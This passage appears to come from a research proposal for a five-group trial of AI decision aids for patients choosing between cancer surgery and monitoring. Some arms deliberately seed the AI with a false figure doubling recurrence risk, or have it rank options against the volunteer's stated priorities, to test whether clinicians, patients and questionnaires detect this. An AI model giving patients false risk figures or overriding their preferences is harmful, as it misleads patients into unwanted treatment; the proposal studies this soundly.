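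| Group | AI's prediction | AI ranks the options by | AI recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Right | The volunteer's own priorities | Monitoring |
| B | Right | The chance of cancer returning | Surgery |
| C | Wrong | The volunteer's own priorities | Surgery |
| D | Wrong | The chance of cancer returning | Surgery |
| E | None | No ranking | Nothing |

The wrong prediction would be a seeded error that doubles the risk of cancer returning under monitoring from 25% to 50%. The clinician's notes would contain enough information to expose it. The main outcome would be the share of volunteers who end up with monitoring, and each comparison would answer a different question:

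- *A and E*: does accurate AI that fits the patient add anything to education and a preference exercise? The Jayakumar trials could not test this.
- *A and B*: do the clinician and volunteer notice when a ranking based on correct figures ignores the volunteer's priorities?
- *A and C*: do they catch a false figure when the AI has understood the volunteer's priorities?
- *B and D*: how much extra harm does the false figure do when the AI was already recommending the wrong option?
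- *C and D*: is a false figure more persuasive when it comes with a ranking tailored to the volunteer?

The study would need about 80 consultations per group, or 400 in all, to detect a drop from 80% choosing monitoring in one group to 60% in another. It would need more if each clinician saw several volunteers.

The trial could also test the measures themselves. Observers would score recordings with OPTION-5, and volunteers would fill in CollaboRATE and the Decisional Conflict Scale. If volunteers in group B chose surgery but gave CollaboRATE scores as high as those in group A, researchers could not rely on that questionnaire to detect an AI that overrides patients' preferences. If volunteers in group C felt as sure of their choice as those in group A, a low decisional conflict score in a trial of an AI tool would not be evidence that the tool had informed patients correctly.
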